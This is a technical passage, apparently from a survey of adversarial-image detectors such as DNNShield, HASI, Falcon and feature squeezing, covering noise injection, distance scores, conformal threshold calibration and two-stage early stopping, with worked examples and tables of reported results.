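where x is the original image and x_n is the image with noise. The first term favours strong noise, which should disturb adversarial images. The second penalises the distance that the noise moves the image and is meant to protect clean ones. Since the noise is σn, that distance is σ‖n‖, as long as no pixel reaches the end of its range. Setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero gives

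$$-\frac{1}{\sigma^2} + 0.1\,\lVert n\rVert = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{10}{\lVert n\rVert}}$$

The ideal strength therefore depends only on the pattern's length. A pattern of length 10 gets a strength of 1, and one of length 40 gets 0.5. A perfectly trained generator would reproduce this formula. The main difference from DNNShield is that the classifier's confidence doesn't affect the strength.

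Shen and colleagues tested the two generators by replacing one at a time. They used ImageNet and two attacks: DSA, a low-query attack on commercial services from 2024, and AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false positive rate.

| Version | DSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Full Falcon | 90.0% | 93.8% |
| Gaussian noise as the pattern | 51.1% | 47.8% |
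| High-pass filter as the pattern | 57.4% | 56.7% |
| Shrinking and enlarging as the pattern | 60.9% | 61.2% |
| Fixed strength of 0.5 | 76.6% | 75.4% |
| Fixed strength of 1.0 | 84.7% | 83.3% |
| Fixed strength of 1.5 | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Fixed strength of 2.0 | 74.5% | 74.1% |

The noise pattern contributes most. Simpler ways of extracting fine detail, such as a high-pass filter, scored about 30 points lower or worse, so the learned compression does more than pick out edges. Choosing the noise strength for each image added 5 to 10 points over the best fixed strength.

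These results support Falcon better than the accompanying theorem does. Shen and colleagues prove that a clean image will usually have the higher tolerance if two conditions hold. The noise must always point more towards the boundary for the adversarial image than for the clean one, and the clean image must usually be further from its boundary. They assume the first condition. To test the second, they moved outwards from each image in 1,000 random directions until the label changed, and found that the clean image was further from its boundary in 95% to 96% of cases. But the proof uses the shortest distance to the boundary, which random directions are likely to miss. Roth and colleagues measured the shortest distance and found that clean images were slightly closer to a boundary than adversarial ones.

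Falcon's noise is also less reliable against adversarial patches, which are visible stickers that replace part of the image. With patches covering 6% to 10% of the image, some adversarial images tolerated at least as much noise as the clean originals. Shen and colleagues argue that this happens because a patch can be conspicuous, which lets the attacker push the image much further past the boundary.

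### Noise in the weights and activations

Adding Gaussian noise to the weights is an old idea. *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes a defence by Gu and Rigazio that adds separately drawn noise to every input value and every weight, then runs the network. The study also tests a version that changes only the weights. Both versions use a single standard deviation throughout, so a large, important weight gets noise of the same scale as a tiny one.

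Small noise of this kind does little harm to accuracy on ordinary inputs. In *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018), accuracy fell from 84.0% to 83.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 96.2% on traffic signs, and it didn't change on MNIST. The study also reports that the noise made the networks much more robust. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) found no significant improvement on CIFAR-10 from adding random numbers to the weights or multiplying them by random factors, and more noise only lowered the accuracy. Both studies measured whether the noisy network gave the right answer, which is harder than detecting an attack, so neither result rules out weight noise for a detector.

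The effect of the noise also depends on which layer receives it. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) replaces some activations with random values during training and, optionally, during inference. Accuracy fell more when the random values entered later layers. The proposed explanation is that early noise passes through more layers, which can learn to compensate for it. If a detector adds noise only after training, the layers have not learned to do this.

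Wang and colleagues also add noise inside the network, but they reuse the same set of mutated models for every input. HASI and DNNShield alter the network again for each perturbed pass.

In the HASI paper, Samavatian and colleagues argue that noise in the model, scaled to confidence, detects strong attacks better than noise in the image. However, their experiments compare different amounts of model noise and don't test image noise scaled the same way, so it's unclear how much of the benefit comes from the noise's location and how much from the scaling. A more practical reason to put noise in the model is that removing some of its weights reduces the calculations needed on suitable hardware.

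### DNNShield's random weight dropping

DNNShield makes noise by ignoring some of the weights. In an image classifier, most layers consist of filters, small sets of weights that the network slides across its input to detect a particular pattern. For each perturbed pass, DNNShield does the following:

1. It reads the model's confidence from the reference pass.
2. It converts the confidence into a sparsification rate, the largest share of weights that any filter may lose. Higher confidence means a higher rate.
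3. For each filter, it draws a random rate between zero and that limit.
4. It drops that share of the filter's weights, starting with the smallest.
5. It runs the model on the image with the remaining weights.

DNNShield precomputes a table of weight cutoffs for each filter and rate so that it doesn't have to sort the weights every time. It ignores weights below the cutoff. The next perturbed pass uses new random rates. Samavatian and colleagues don't give a formula for the second step, so anyone rebuilding the detector would have to work out the relation between confidence and rate.

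Suppose a filter has the weights 0.90, −0.60, 0.30, −0.10 and 0.05, and each receives an input of 1 from the image, so the filter's output is their sum, 0.55. If the limit is 60% and the random rate is 40%, DNNShield drops the two weights with the smallest absolute values, 0.05 and −0.10. It ignores the sign because a large negative weight matters as much as a large positive one. Without these two weights, the output is 0.60, a change of 0.05. Dropping two weights at random could instead remove 0.90 and 0.30, which would change the output to −0.65.

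Samavatian and colleagues tried dropping weights at random and dropping the smallest first. With random dropping, the detector flagged more than 90% of benign inputs, because losing even a few large weights can change the result completely. Dropping the smallest first gave a high detection rate with few false positives. It also allows finer control, since each weight dropped adds only slightly more disturbance than the one before.

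Fixed limits were also tested, with noise still added to the smallest weights first. A 20% limit made the noise too weak to detect the attacks. At 80%, the detector flagged a very large share of benign inputs.

### Scaling the noise to the confidence

The main evidence for confidence-scaled noise comes from a separate experiment on VGG16. Samavatian and colleagues put noise into the activations instead of dropping weights. With fixed noise below 50%, the detector caught very few attacks. At 100%, it caught most of them but also flagged about 80% of benign inputs. When they varied the noise with confidence, it caught most attacks and flagged few benign inputs.

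A higher threshold would lower the 80% false positive rate. The HASI paper also compares the whole range of L1 distances for benign and adversarial images, which is more informative than the rate at one threshold. With 10% noise, the distances were small and the two distributions were almost identical. With 90% noise, the distances were larger for both groups, but the distributions still overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them cleanly. Confidence-scaled noise separated them best, which fits the earlier L1 measurements on VGG16.

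Probability is a poor measure of confidence for this purpose, because it barely changes once it is near 100%. Samavatian and colleagues therefore use a Z-score, which says how many standard deviations the top logit lies above the average logit:

$$Z = \frac{z_{\max} - \bar{z}}{s}$$

Here z̄ is the average of all the logits for the image and s is their standard deviation. In one example, a slightly distorted adversarial image had a Z-score of 4.18, and a stronger version of the same image had a Z-score of 12.

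The Z-score does not always rise and fall with the logit margin. Multiplying every logit by 10 makes the margin ten times larger but leaves the Z-score unchanged, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor. The Z-score also depends little on the runner-up. With 1,000 classes, it is highest when one logit stands above 999 equal ones, where it reaches √999, or 31.6. If two logits tie for first above 998 equal ones, the Z-score is still 22.3, although the margin is zero. A benign image with two nearly tied classes could therefore receive strong noise when even weak noise would change its label.

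Scaling the noise with confidence also gives attackers some control over its strength, because they can choose how confident the wrong answer is. Lower confidence brings weaker noise, but it usually also leaves the image closer to the boundary, where weaker noise is enough to change the answer. The method relies on these two effects roughly balancing.

### Random and deterministic noise

Noise is deterministic if the same image always receives the same change. Feature squeezing's filters are deterministic, and so is Falcon's noise, because its two generators always return the same pattern and strength for the same image. An attacker with a copy of such a detector can calculate the perturbed pass exactly for any image, check the output distance, and adjust the image until the detector accepts it. Samavatian and colleagues make the same objection to defences that use less precise arithmetic,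 because an attacker can reproduce the errors.

Xu and colleagues show how an attacker could exploit a known cutoff. Their 1-bit filter turns values below 0.5 into black and values above it into white. An attacker can draw any picture using only the values 0.49 and 0.51, and it will look plain grey to a person but become sharp black and white after filtering. The full detector would easily catch this trick because the outputs for the grey image and the filtered one would differ. A system that used only the filtered image would have no second output to compare.

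If the noise is random, an attacker who knows exactly how the detector generates it still can't predict the next draw. Xu and colleagues tested the benefit of randomness on MNIST by replacing the fixed cutoff of 0.5 with one drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.0625. The attacks were built to fool both the classifier and the detector, with no limit on how much they could change the image. The table gives the attacks' success rates.

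| Attacker's goal | Fixed cutoff | Random cutoff | Random cutoff, attacker prepared for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | 68% | 17.0% | 46.5% |
| The next class | 44% | 16.2% | 34.5% |
| The least likely class | 24% | 7.6% | 28.5% |

Random cutoffs greatly reduced the success of attacks designed for a fixed one. An attacker who prepared for this by looking for images that worked at cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together regained much of that success. Those three values span the range that contains about 89% of the random cutoffs. For the least likely class, the prepared attacker succeeded more often than the original attacker had against the fixed cutoff. However, the prepared attacks distorted the images more, and many became unrecognisable.

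An attacker can also plan for the whole noise distribution. *May the Noise be with you* (2023) did this against a classifier that adds Gaussian noise in its first layer, using a formula for the noise's average effect instead of guessing individual draws. At a noise level of 0.6, a single-step attack made the noisy MNIST classifier almost as vulnerable as an unprotected one. The attack only had to change the classifier's answer, since there was no detector to evade, but the result shows that hiding the draw gives little protection when the average effect is easy to calculate.

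An attacker with full knowledge of DNNShield can work out everything about the perturbed pass except the random dropping rate for each filter. The attacker can run the reference pass and use its confidence to find the limit on those rates, and the order in which each filter loses its weights is fixed. The attacker can't predict how a particular pass will turn out, but can simulate many sets of rates to estimate how often an image will escape detection.

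Random noise also lets the same image pass on one attempt and fail on another. If a detector catches an image 90% of the time, with fresh noise on each attempt, an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once. A deterministic detector would give the same result all ten times. An operator who uses random noise therefore has more reason to watch for repeated submissions, or to block a user after the first alarm.

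## Scoring the difference and choosing a threshold

A detector's results depend on how it computes the distance between the clean and perturbed outputs and where it sets the threshold. Different scores measure different kinds of change, and a threshold that works for one model, dataset or attack can fail on another.

### Four ways to score a change

Write p for the probabilities from the reference pass and p′ for those from the perturbed pass. The L1 distance is

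$$d = \sum_i |p_i - p'_i|$$

The L1 distance between the two passes' probability vectors reaches its maximum of 2 when each pass puts all the probability on one class and the two classes differ. Xu and colleagues chose this distance for feature squeezing because it was a natural measure, found that it worked well, and left open whether another measure would work better.

The simplest score is the label change, which is 1 if the top class differs between the clean and perturbed passes and 0 otherwise. Its average over several perturbed passes is the label change rate.

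A third score is the change in top-class confidence, |max p − max p′|, where the top class may differ between the two passes.

The fourth score looks inside the network. Before a network scores the classes, it turns the image into a list of features, called an embedding. If f(x) is the embedding of the original image and f(x′) that of the noisy one, the relative movement is

$$\tau = \frac{\lVert f(x') - f(x)\rVert}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}$$

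The table applies the first three scores to four made-up cases.

| Case | Reference pass | Perturbed pass | L1 distance | New label | Change in top confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence falls | (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.60 | No | 0.30 |
| Class switches at equal confidence | (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) | (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | 1.70 | Yes | 0 |
| Near tie reverses | (0.50, 0.48, 0.02) | (0.48, 0.50, 0.02) | 0.04 | Yes | 0 |
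| Very large margin shrinks | (1.00, 0.00, 0.00) | (1.00, 0.00, 0.00) | 0.00 | No | 0 |

The change in top-class confidence misses the second case because the model is as confident in its new answer as it was in the old one. Kalita and Singh point out this flaw in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* and test two alternatives. The first tracks the probability of the original class, which falls by 0.85 in this case. The second is the total variation distance (half the L1 distance), which is also 0.85. Neither made much difference to their consistency score, whose AUROC for finding ordinary mistakes was 0.819 with top-class confidence, 0.817 with original-class probability and 0.828 with total variation. The consistency score also counts label changes, which probably catch most of what the change in top-class confidence misses.

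Counting label changes has the opposite weakness. It treats the near tie as a full change and misses the first case, where the model's confidence fell by a third. It still detected the PGD attacks in the same study fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.77.

In the last case, suppose that the top logit falls from 70 to 20 while the other two stay at 0. The noise has removed most of the margin, but the confidence still rounds to 100% in both passes. *PASA* (2024) therefore applies the L1 distance to the logits, which gives 50. However, a distance between logits has no upper limit and depends on the scale of the model's logits. It also counts changes that don't affect the probabilities, such as a rise of 5 in all three logits, which gives a distance of 15.

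Probability scores can also be too small when a model has little confidence to lose. Kalita and Singh trained the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network for only 50 steps. It classified 79% of images correctly, but its average confidence was 0.26. The consistency score rated it almost as stable as the fully trained version (0.945 and 0.955), because the confidence barely moved. Huang, Wang and Wang (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Detection by Random Perturbations*, divide the loss by the starting value:

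$$r = \frac{p_a - p'_a}{p_a}$$

Here a is the class predicted in the reference pass. A fall from 0.25 to 0.15 scores 0.40, the same as a fall from 0.90 to 0.54.

Embedding movement was the best score in Kalita and Singh's PGD tests, but it requires access to the network's internals, and part of the movement may be in directions that the final layer ignores. According to Deng and colleagues, strong attacks also tend to shorten CLIP's image embeddings, so dividing the movement by the embedding's length can give an attacked image a higher score even if its embedding moves no further than a clean image's.

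A single number also doesn't show which classes' logits rose and which fell. *HAWKEYE* (Koo, Roth and Bagchi, 2019) compares an image with a copy whose pixel values are rounded down to multiples of a fixed step. It gives the full list of logit differences, rather than their sum, to a small neural network trained to tell benign images from attacked ones. This keeps the pattern of the change, but training the detector requires examples of attacks.

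### The largest distance or the average

With several perturbed passes, the detector also has to combine their distances. Xu and colleagues take the largest:

$$d_{\text{joint}} = \max\left(d^{(1)}, d^{(2)}, \ldots\right)$$

A detector with several filters can use the maximum distance as its score, on the assumption that different filters work against different attacks and that the filter suited to a given attack will produce the largest distance. But for a benign image, the maximum comes from whichever filter damages the image most, so adding filters can raise the false positive rate. If three independent filters each flagged 5% of benign images, together they would flag about 14%. To keep the total at 5%, each filter could flag only about 1.7%.

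In Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the thresholds for filters used alone at a 5% false positive rate were 0.33 for the 5-bit colour filter, 0.29 for non-local means, and 1.13 for the more destructive median filter. The joint detector's threshold was 1.14, so a distance of 0.80 under the colour filter would raise an alarm if that filter worked alone, but not in the joint detector. As a result, the joint detector caught 84.5% of successful attacks, barely more than the median filter alone (83.6%). On ImageNet the gain was larger, from 81.6% to 85.9%. They expected separate thresholds for each filter to do better.

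Koo and colleagues instead raise an alarm only if two detectors both flag the input. On MNIST, detectors with steps of 64 and 128 had false positive rates of 3.8% and 5.1% separately and 0.2% together, about what independent errors would give. On ImageNet, two detectors with rates of 18% to 19% had a combined rate of 8.8%. Independent errors would have given 3.5%, so the two detectors often made the same mistakes. Requiring agreement also lowered the detection rate for slight attacks.

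When the noise is random, every pass is a repeat of the same measurement, and averaging makes more sense. HASI and DNNShield both average. Suppose that each pass measures an image's typical distance with an independent random error of standard deviation s. The variances of independent errors add up, so the sum of n errors has variance ns². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves

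$$\text{standard deviation of the average} = \sqrt{\frac{ns^2}{n^2}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Averaging four passes halves the random error, and averaging sixteen reduces it to a quarter, but the typical distances don't change. If adversarial images typically move 0.6 further than benign ones, that difference is still 0.6 after a thousand passes. If the two groups typically move equally far, averaging more passes only gives a more precise estimate of the same value.

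Averaging also doesn't remove the variation between images. Suppose that typical distances average 0.3 across benign images and 0.9 across adversarial ones, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each group. Suppose also that the random error of one pass has a standard deviation of 0.4 and that the threshold is 0.6. The table treats all the variation as normally distributed, which is an approximation because the L1 distance can't go below 0 or above 2.

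| Passes | Random error | Total standard deviation | Share of each group on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 27% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 20% |
| 16 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 17% |
| No limit | 0 | 0.30 | 16% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few passes. After that, differences between images account for nearly all the errors. Repeating a deterministic filter doesn't help.

The largest distance across several random passes tends to rise as the detector runs more of them. In this example, the largest of 4 distances would be about 0.41 above the image's typical distance, and the largest of 16 about 0.71 above, for both benign and adversarial images. A threshold for the maximum is therefore valid only for a fixed number of passes. The same is true of a threshold for the average, because the average varies less with more passes.

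The maximum distance is a better score than the average when noise rarely changes an adversarial image's class but has a large effect when it does. Suppose an image changes class in one pass out of 20, with a distance of 1.40 in that pass and 0.10 in the others. Its average distance is about 0.17. But in 50 passes there is a 92% chance of at least one change, so the maximum will usually be 1.40.

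Huang and colleagues keep more of the distribution by recording 17 quantiles of the relative losses from all the passes, from 10% to 90% in steps of five percentage points. A classifier trained on benign and attacked images then uses those 17 numbers to label the input. On CIFAR-10, it had an AUROC of 0.957 against the Carlini-Wagner attack, compared with 0.916 for the best single feature-squeezing filter. Using quantiles makes the detector less sensitive to a single outlying pass, but for the same reason it would mostly miss an image that changes class once in 20 passes.

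### Setting the threshold from benign inputs

Operators usually set the threshold without using any attacks. They run the complete detector on benign images that were not used for training, collect the distances, and pick a value that only a chosen share of them exceed. Most detectors need one threshold, but HASI and DNNShield need two.

Take 1,000 benign images and a target false positive rate α of 5%. The operator sorts the n = 1,000 distances from smallest to largest and uses the one at rank

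$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil = \lceil 0.95 \times 1{,}001 \rceil = 951$$

The brackets mean rounding up. The detector will flag any image whose distance is above the 951st, as 49 of the calibration images are.

The formula uses n + 1 because it counts the new image as well as the n already scored. The 1,000 sorted distances leave 1,001 places where a new one can fall: below the smallest, between two neighbours or above the largest. If the new image is benign and comes from the same source, each place is equally likely. Fifty of them lie above the 951st distance, so the chance of a false alarm is 50/1,001, just under 5%. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution, as long as there are no ties. Statisticians call the method split conformal calibration.

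The 5% is an average over all the sets of 1,000 images that the operator might have drawn. A particular set can be unlucky. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) gives the distribution of the true false positive rate for one set:

$$\text{FPR} \sim \text{Beta}(\ell,\; n + 1 - \ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$$

In this example ℓ is 50, and the distribution has a mean of 5.0% and a standard deviation of 0.69 percentage points. About 95% of calibration sets will produce a true rate between 3.7% and 6.4%. The standard deviation is close to √(α(1 − α)/n), so halving it takes four times as many images. With 100 images, the standard deviation would be 2.2 points.

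Low target rates need more data, because only a few images lie above the threshold. The same study notes that with a target of 1% and 1,600 calibration images, the true rate can still exceed 1.5%. Under the Beta formula, the chance of this is about 3%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) checked the formula on photographs of house numbers. It split them into separate calibration sets of 10,000, computed the rate for each set on the remaining 521,131 images, and found that the spread of these rates was very close to the prediction.

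For feature squeezing, Xu and colleagues set thresholds on half of their benign images and tested them on the other half. They aimed for a 5% false positive rate and measured 3.98% on MNIST, 4.93% on CIFAR-10 and 8.33% on ImageNet. Each half of the ImageNet set had only about 450 benign images, so the difference between the target and the measured rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The ImageNet rate is more than two standard errors above the target, which could be chance but is a large miss for a result they describe as near 5%.

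Counting label changes makes calibration harder because it produces many ties. With six passes, the label change rate has only seven possible values. If 12% of benign images change label at least once and 3% at least twice, the operator can choose a false positive rate of 12% or 3%, but needs a tie-breaking rule to get a rate in between.

Calibration can also put different scores on a common scale. An image's p-value is the share of benign images that score at least as high, counting the new image itself:

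$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{calibration distances} \ge d\}}{n+1}$$

If 20 of the 1,000 calibration images score at least as high as the input, its p-value is 21/1,001, or 2.1%. In the feature-squeezing detector, a distance of 0.80 would have a low p-value under the colour filter and a much higher one under the median filter. A joint detector could compare p-values instead of raw distances, but it would still have to correct for making three comparisons.

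### Thresholds tuned to known attacks

Calibrating the threshold on benign images controls the false positive rate, but the detection rate depends on the attack and cannot be measured from benign images alone. An operator could instead collect examples of known attacks and choose the threshold that best separates them from benign images, but the best threshold for one attack may be wrong for another.

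Koo and colleagues found that feature squeezing on MNIST needed a lower threshold to catch weaker attacks reliably. At an attack strength of 32 pixel levels out of 255, one threshold caught 91% of attacks with 3.8% false positives. At a strength of 2, the same threshold caught only 58%. Lowering it enough to catch 90% of these weaker attacks raised the false positive rate to 17.9%. On ImageNet, feature squeezing needed a false positive rate of 80.8% to come close to HAWKEYE's detection rates.

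Koo and colleagues blame the use of a single L1 threshold for making detection depend on attack strength, but the results of their own detector, HAWKEYE, also depend on it. With its main setting, a step of 64, HAWKEYE caught every fast gradient sign attack of strength 16 or 32 on MNIST, 63% at strength 4 and only 17% at strength 2, all with a false positive rate of 3.8%. Koo and colleagues argue that missing weak attacks matters less on MNIST because few of them fool the classifier. This argument doesn't apply to ImageNet, where more than 85% of attacks succeeded at strength 2.

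A detector trained on one attack can work on another. Huang and colleagues trained their detector on the basic iterative method, a forerunner of PGD, and it caught 95% of Carlini-Wagner images on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false positive rate. Training on Carlini-Wagner images raised this only to 98.7%. But both attacks make small changes over many steps, so the test provides little evidence of how well the detector would work on very different attacks.

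Some detectors set their threshold without adversarial examples but use them to choose other settings. *PASA* sets its thresholds using benign images, so its false positive rate doesn't depend on adversarial examples. But it also tries several noise levels and keeps the one that works best for detecting a set of adversarial images.

### Which direction counts as suspicious

Most detectors treat a large distance as a sign of attack, but adversarial images can produce smaller distances than clean ones, as the CLIP results showed. *PASA* added Gaussian noise to both kinds of image and measured the L1 distance between the logits. On MNIST, the distance was larger for adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, it was smaller for adversarial images, and smallest for the strongest attacks. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet gave the same result as CIFAR-10. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5% of the pixel range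 on MNIST but 15% on CIFAR-10, so the type of image may not be the only cause of the difference.

Detectors that follow the usual rule of treating large distances as suspicious did very badly in these tests. The table gives the AUROC of feature squeezing on a CIFAR-10 ResNet. The last column gives the AUROC for the same scores if *small* distances are treated as suspicious instead.

| Attack | Large distance suspicious | Small distance suspicious |
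|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| PGD, 32/255 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Fast gradient sign, 8/255 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.84 | 0.16 |

With a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign images, feature squeezing caught 1.8% of the PGD images at 8/255, so it flagged attacked images less often than benign ones. Hu and colleagues' detector, which compares the probabilities before and after adding noise, caught none of the PGD images.

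The table also shows that reversing the test isn't enough, because the right direction depends on the model, the images, the noise and the attack. On the same network and dataset, detecting PGD and detecting Carlini-Wagner require opposite directions. On MNIST, feature squeezing worked in the usual direction against PGD at 8/255 (0.90) but was no better than guessing at 64/255 (0.48).

PASA combines the change in the logits with the change in a map of which pixels influenced the prediction. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, its AUROC was 0.83 for PGD at 8/255 and 0.98 at 32/255, compared with 0.25 and 0.13 for feature squeezing. Feature squeezing would have reached 0.75 and 0.87 if it had flagged small differences instead of large ones, so most of PASA's lead on these attacks comes from the direction of the test.

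Benign images show only which distances are normal. To learn whether attacks raise or lower the distance, an operator has to test attacked images for each model and dataset, using several attacks of different strengths. Alternatively, the detector can flag both extremes. With 1,000 calibration images, it would flag distances below the 25th smallest or above the 976th, which puts 2.5% of benign images in each tail. This keeps the false positive rate at 5% without a choice of direction, but each threshold is more extreme than a one-sided threshold would be, and the detector still misses attacks whose distances fall in the normal range.

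### When a threshold goes stale

The 5% guarantee assumes that new benign images come from the same source as the calibration images and pass through the same model and detector. If any of these changes, the old threshold may no longer give 5%.

A new model usually needs a new threshold even if the images are the same. When Samavatian and colleagues tested feature squeezing on ImageNet, they used a threshold of 1.022 for VGG16 and 1.229 for ResNet50. The thresholds of Xu and colleagues' best joint detectors ranged from 0.0029 on MNIST to 1.2128 on ImageNet, a factor of about 400. Retraining a model can also change how its outputs respond to noise. Detectors that use internal features depend even more on the specific network, because another network's features can differ in meaning and size. *GraphRectify* (2026) studies how to transfer a detector between networks and treats the detector's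 structure separately from the classifier's behaviour.

The kind of image can also have a large effect on the false positive rate. In Kalita and Singh's tests on unattacked images, the same slight Gaussian noise changed 1.8% of the pretrained convolutional networks' labels on STL-10, a set of everyday photographs, and 21.9% on retinal scans. These would have been the false positive rates of a detector that flagged every label change, acceptable on the photographs but too high to be useful on the scans.

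Smaller shifts matter because the threshold sits in the tail of the benign distribution. If benign distances are normally distributed and their average rises by half a standard deviation, a 5% false positive rate becomes 12.6%. If the average falls by the same amount, the rate drops to 1.6%, but the threshold is then higher than it needs to be, and the detector may miss attacks that a lower one would catch.

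Ordinary changes in lighting or a dirty lens can set off a detector. When Koo and colleagues darkened images by 64 levels out of 255, HAWKEYE flagged 98.7% of them on MNIST and 82.2% on ImageNet. It also flagged most images with small black dots imitating dirt on a camera. The researchers count these detections as successes because such images can mislead a classifier. For an operator who wants to detect attacks, though, many would be false alarms, and a camera that runs from day into night could produce many of them.

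An operator can watch for such shifts without labels by tracking the model's outputs. Kalita and Singh tested alarms for shifted images, setting the threshold on some kinds of corruption and evaluating it on others. The model's confidence alone reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on shifted and unshifted images) of 0.94, against 0.72 for their consistency score. Confidence on the reference pass may therefore be a better guide than the output distance to when the detector needs recalibrating.

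To recalibrate, the operator collects recent images, runs the detector on them and takes the quantile again. But the recent images may include attacks. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 are adversarial and all have very large distances. They account for 20 of the 49 images above the new threshold, so only 29 of the 980 benign images exceed it, and the false positive rate is about 3% instead of 5%. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that contamination often has this effect, causing a detector to flag too few inputs.

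The effect reverses if the contaminating images have *smaller* distances than benign ones, as PGD images did on CIFAR-10. If 200 of the 1,000 images were of this kind, all 49 images above the threshold would come from the 800 benign ones, and the false positive rate would rise to 6.1%. An attacker who knows the operator recalibrates on live traffic could also submit images with large distances to raise the threshold before the real attack. A calibration set that the operator has collected and checked avoids this, but someone has to keep it up to date.

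## Stopping early with two pairs of thresholds

A detector with one threshold handles an input in the same way whether its distance is close to 0 or right next to the threshold. HASI and DNNShield use four thresholds. Two apply to the first perturbed pass, and the detector stops there if the distance is very small or very large. Otherwise it runs more passes and compares their average distance with the other two thresholds. Factory inspectors have long used a similar plan called double sampling, in which they take a second sample from a batch only if the first doesn't clearly show whether to accept or reject it.

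### The procedure

The outer thresholds are t₁′ and t₂′, and the inner ones are t₁ and t₂. Their order is

$$t_1' \le t_1 < t_2 \le t_2'$$

The pass limit M was 4 or 8 in the experiments. For each input, the detector follows these steps:

1. Run the reference pass and store the probabilities.
2. Use the confidence to set the strength of the noise.
3. Run a perturbed pass and compute its L1 distance from the reference pass.
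4. If the distance is below t₁′, accept the input as benign and stop. If it is above t₂′, flag the input and stop.
5. Otherwise, run another perturbed pass with fresh noise and average all the distances so far, including the first.
6. If the average is below t₁, accept the input and stop. If it is above t₂, flag the input and stop.
7. If M perturbed passes have run, accept the input as benign. If not, go back to step 5.

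The long version of the HASI paper gives details of step 2 that the DNNShield paper leaves out. Samavatian and colleagues make the upper limit on the noise grow exponentially with the confidence, which they measure from the Z-scores of the two highest logits.

The outer thresholds, t₁′ and t₂′, lie on either side of the inner pair, t₁ and t₂. The DNNShield paper and the long HASI paper both test t₁′ only at values up to t₁, and t₂′ only at values from t₂ upwards. The DNNShield paper's wording can obscure this order, because it calls the outer pair "tighter" and the inner pair "more conservative". The outer pair is tighter only in the sense that fewer images meet it. About 80% of benign images fall below t₁′ and about 80% of adversarial ones above t₂′, while t₁ and t₂ take in more of each group. The long HASI paper calls the outer thresholds "greedy", presumably because they end the process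 at the first opportunity.

### Three inputs

The table follows three made-up inputs through the procedure with t₁′ = 0.3, t₁ = 0.6, t₂ = 0.9, t₂′ = 1.3 and M = 4.

| Input | Distances | Average so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.20 | Accepted after one pass |
| B | 0.80, 1.10 | 0.80, 0.95 | Flagged after two passes |
| C | 0.70, 0.80, 0.72, 0.78 | 0.70, 0.75, 0.74, 0.75 | Accepted at the limit |

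Input A's first distance is below 0.3, so the detector needs only one perturbed pass. Input B's first distance is 0.80, between the outer thresholds, and the second pass raises its average above 0.9. The detector would have needed both passes even if the two distances had come in the opposite order, because a first distance of 1.10 is below 1.3. Input C stays between 0.6 and 0.9, and the detector accepts it only because no passes are left.

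A higher limit would probably not help with input C, since each new distance has less effect on the average than the one before. Suppose that the average is 0.75 after n passes. To flag the input on the next pass, the new distance has to be above

$$0.9(n+1) - 0.75n = 0.9 + 0.15n$$

and to clear it, the new distance has to be below 0.6 − 0.15n. On the second pass, this means above 1.05 or below 0.45. On the fifth, it means above 1.50, and even a distance of 0 would no longer clear the input. By the eighth pass, the distance would have to exceed 1.95, when the largest possible value is 2.

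### Why the first pass has its own thresholds

The distance from a single pass is less reliable than an average, so it makes sense to require stronger evidence before stopping early. Suppose a benign image has a typical distance of 0.5, and each pass has independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The detector would wrongly flag this image 9% of the time if it compared the first distance with t₂ = 0.9, but only 0.4% of the time if it used t₂′ = 1.3.

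The weak point is then the second pass, where the average of two distances has a standard deviation of 0.21 and the detector has about a 2.7% chance of flagging the image, roughly seven times the chance on the first pass. The procedure uses the same inner thresholds from the second pass to the last, although the average is much less reliable after two passes than after eight. Thresholds that started far apart and moved closer together with every pass would spread the errors more evenly.

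Some detectors have no undecided band. *Using Undervolting as an on-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (Majumdar, Samavatian and colleagues, 2021) describes one that makes noise by running a chip slightly below its safe voltage, which causes occasional arithmetic errors. It compares one normal pass with one low-voltage pass and flags the input if the labels differ. Because it makes only one comparison, its main setting is the amount of noise. Raising the simulated error rate from 0.02% to 2% increased average detection on ImageNet from 81% to 97%, but lowered the true positive rate for benign images to 80%. Adding HASI's loop to this detector might not help much. Majumdar and colleagues note that low-voltage errors occur in the same places each time on a given chip, so a second low-voltage pass would largely repeat the noise of the first.

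More recently, *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* also used a single threshold, applied to an instability score.

### How quickly the detector decides

For DNNShield, Samavatian and colleagues report that one perturbed pass was enough for more than 80% of benign inputs, and that fewer than 10% needed more than two. Benign inputs therefore needed fewer than 1.4 perturbed passes on average with M = 4, or fewer than 1.8 with M = 8, even if every input that went past the second pass ran to the limit. (The reference pass is extra, and the running time also depends on the hardware.)

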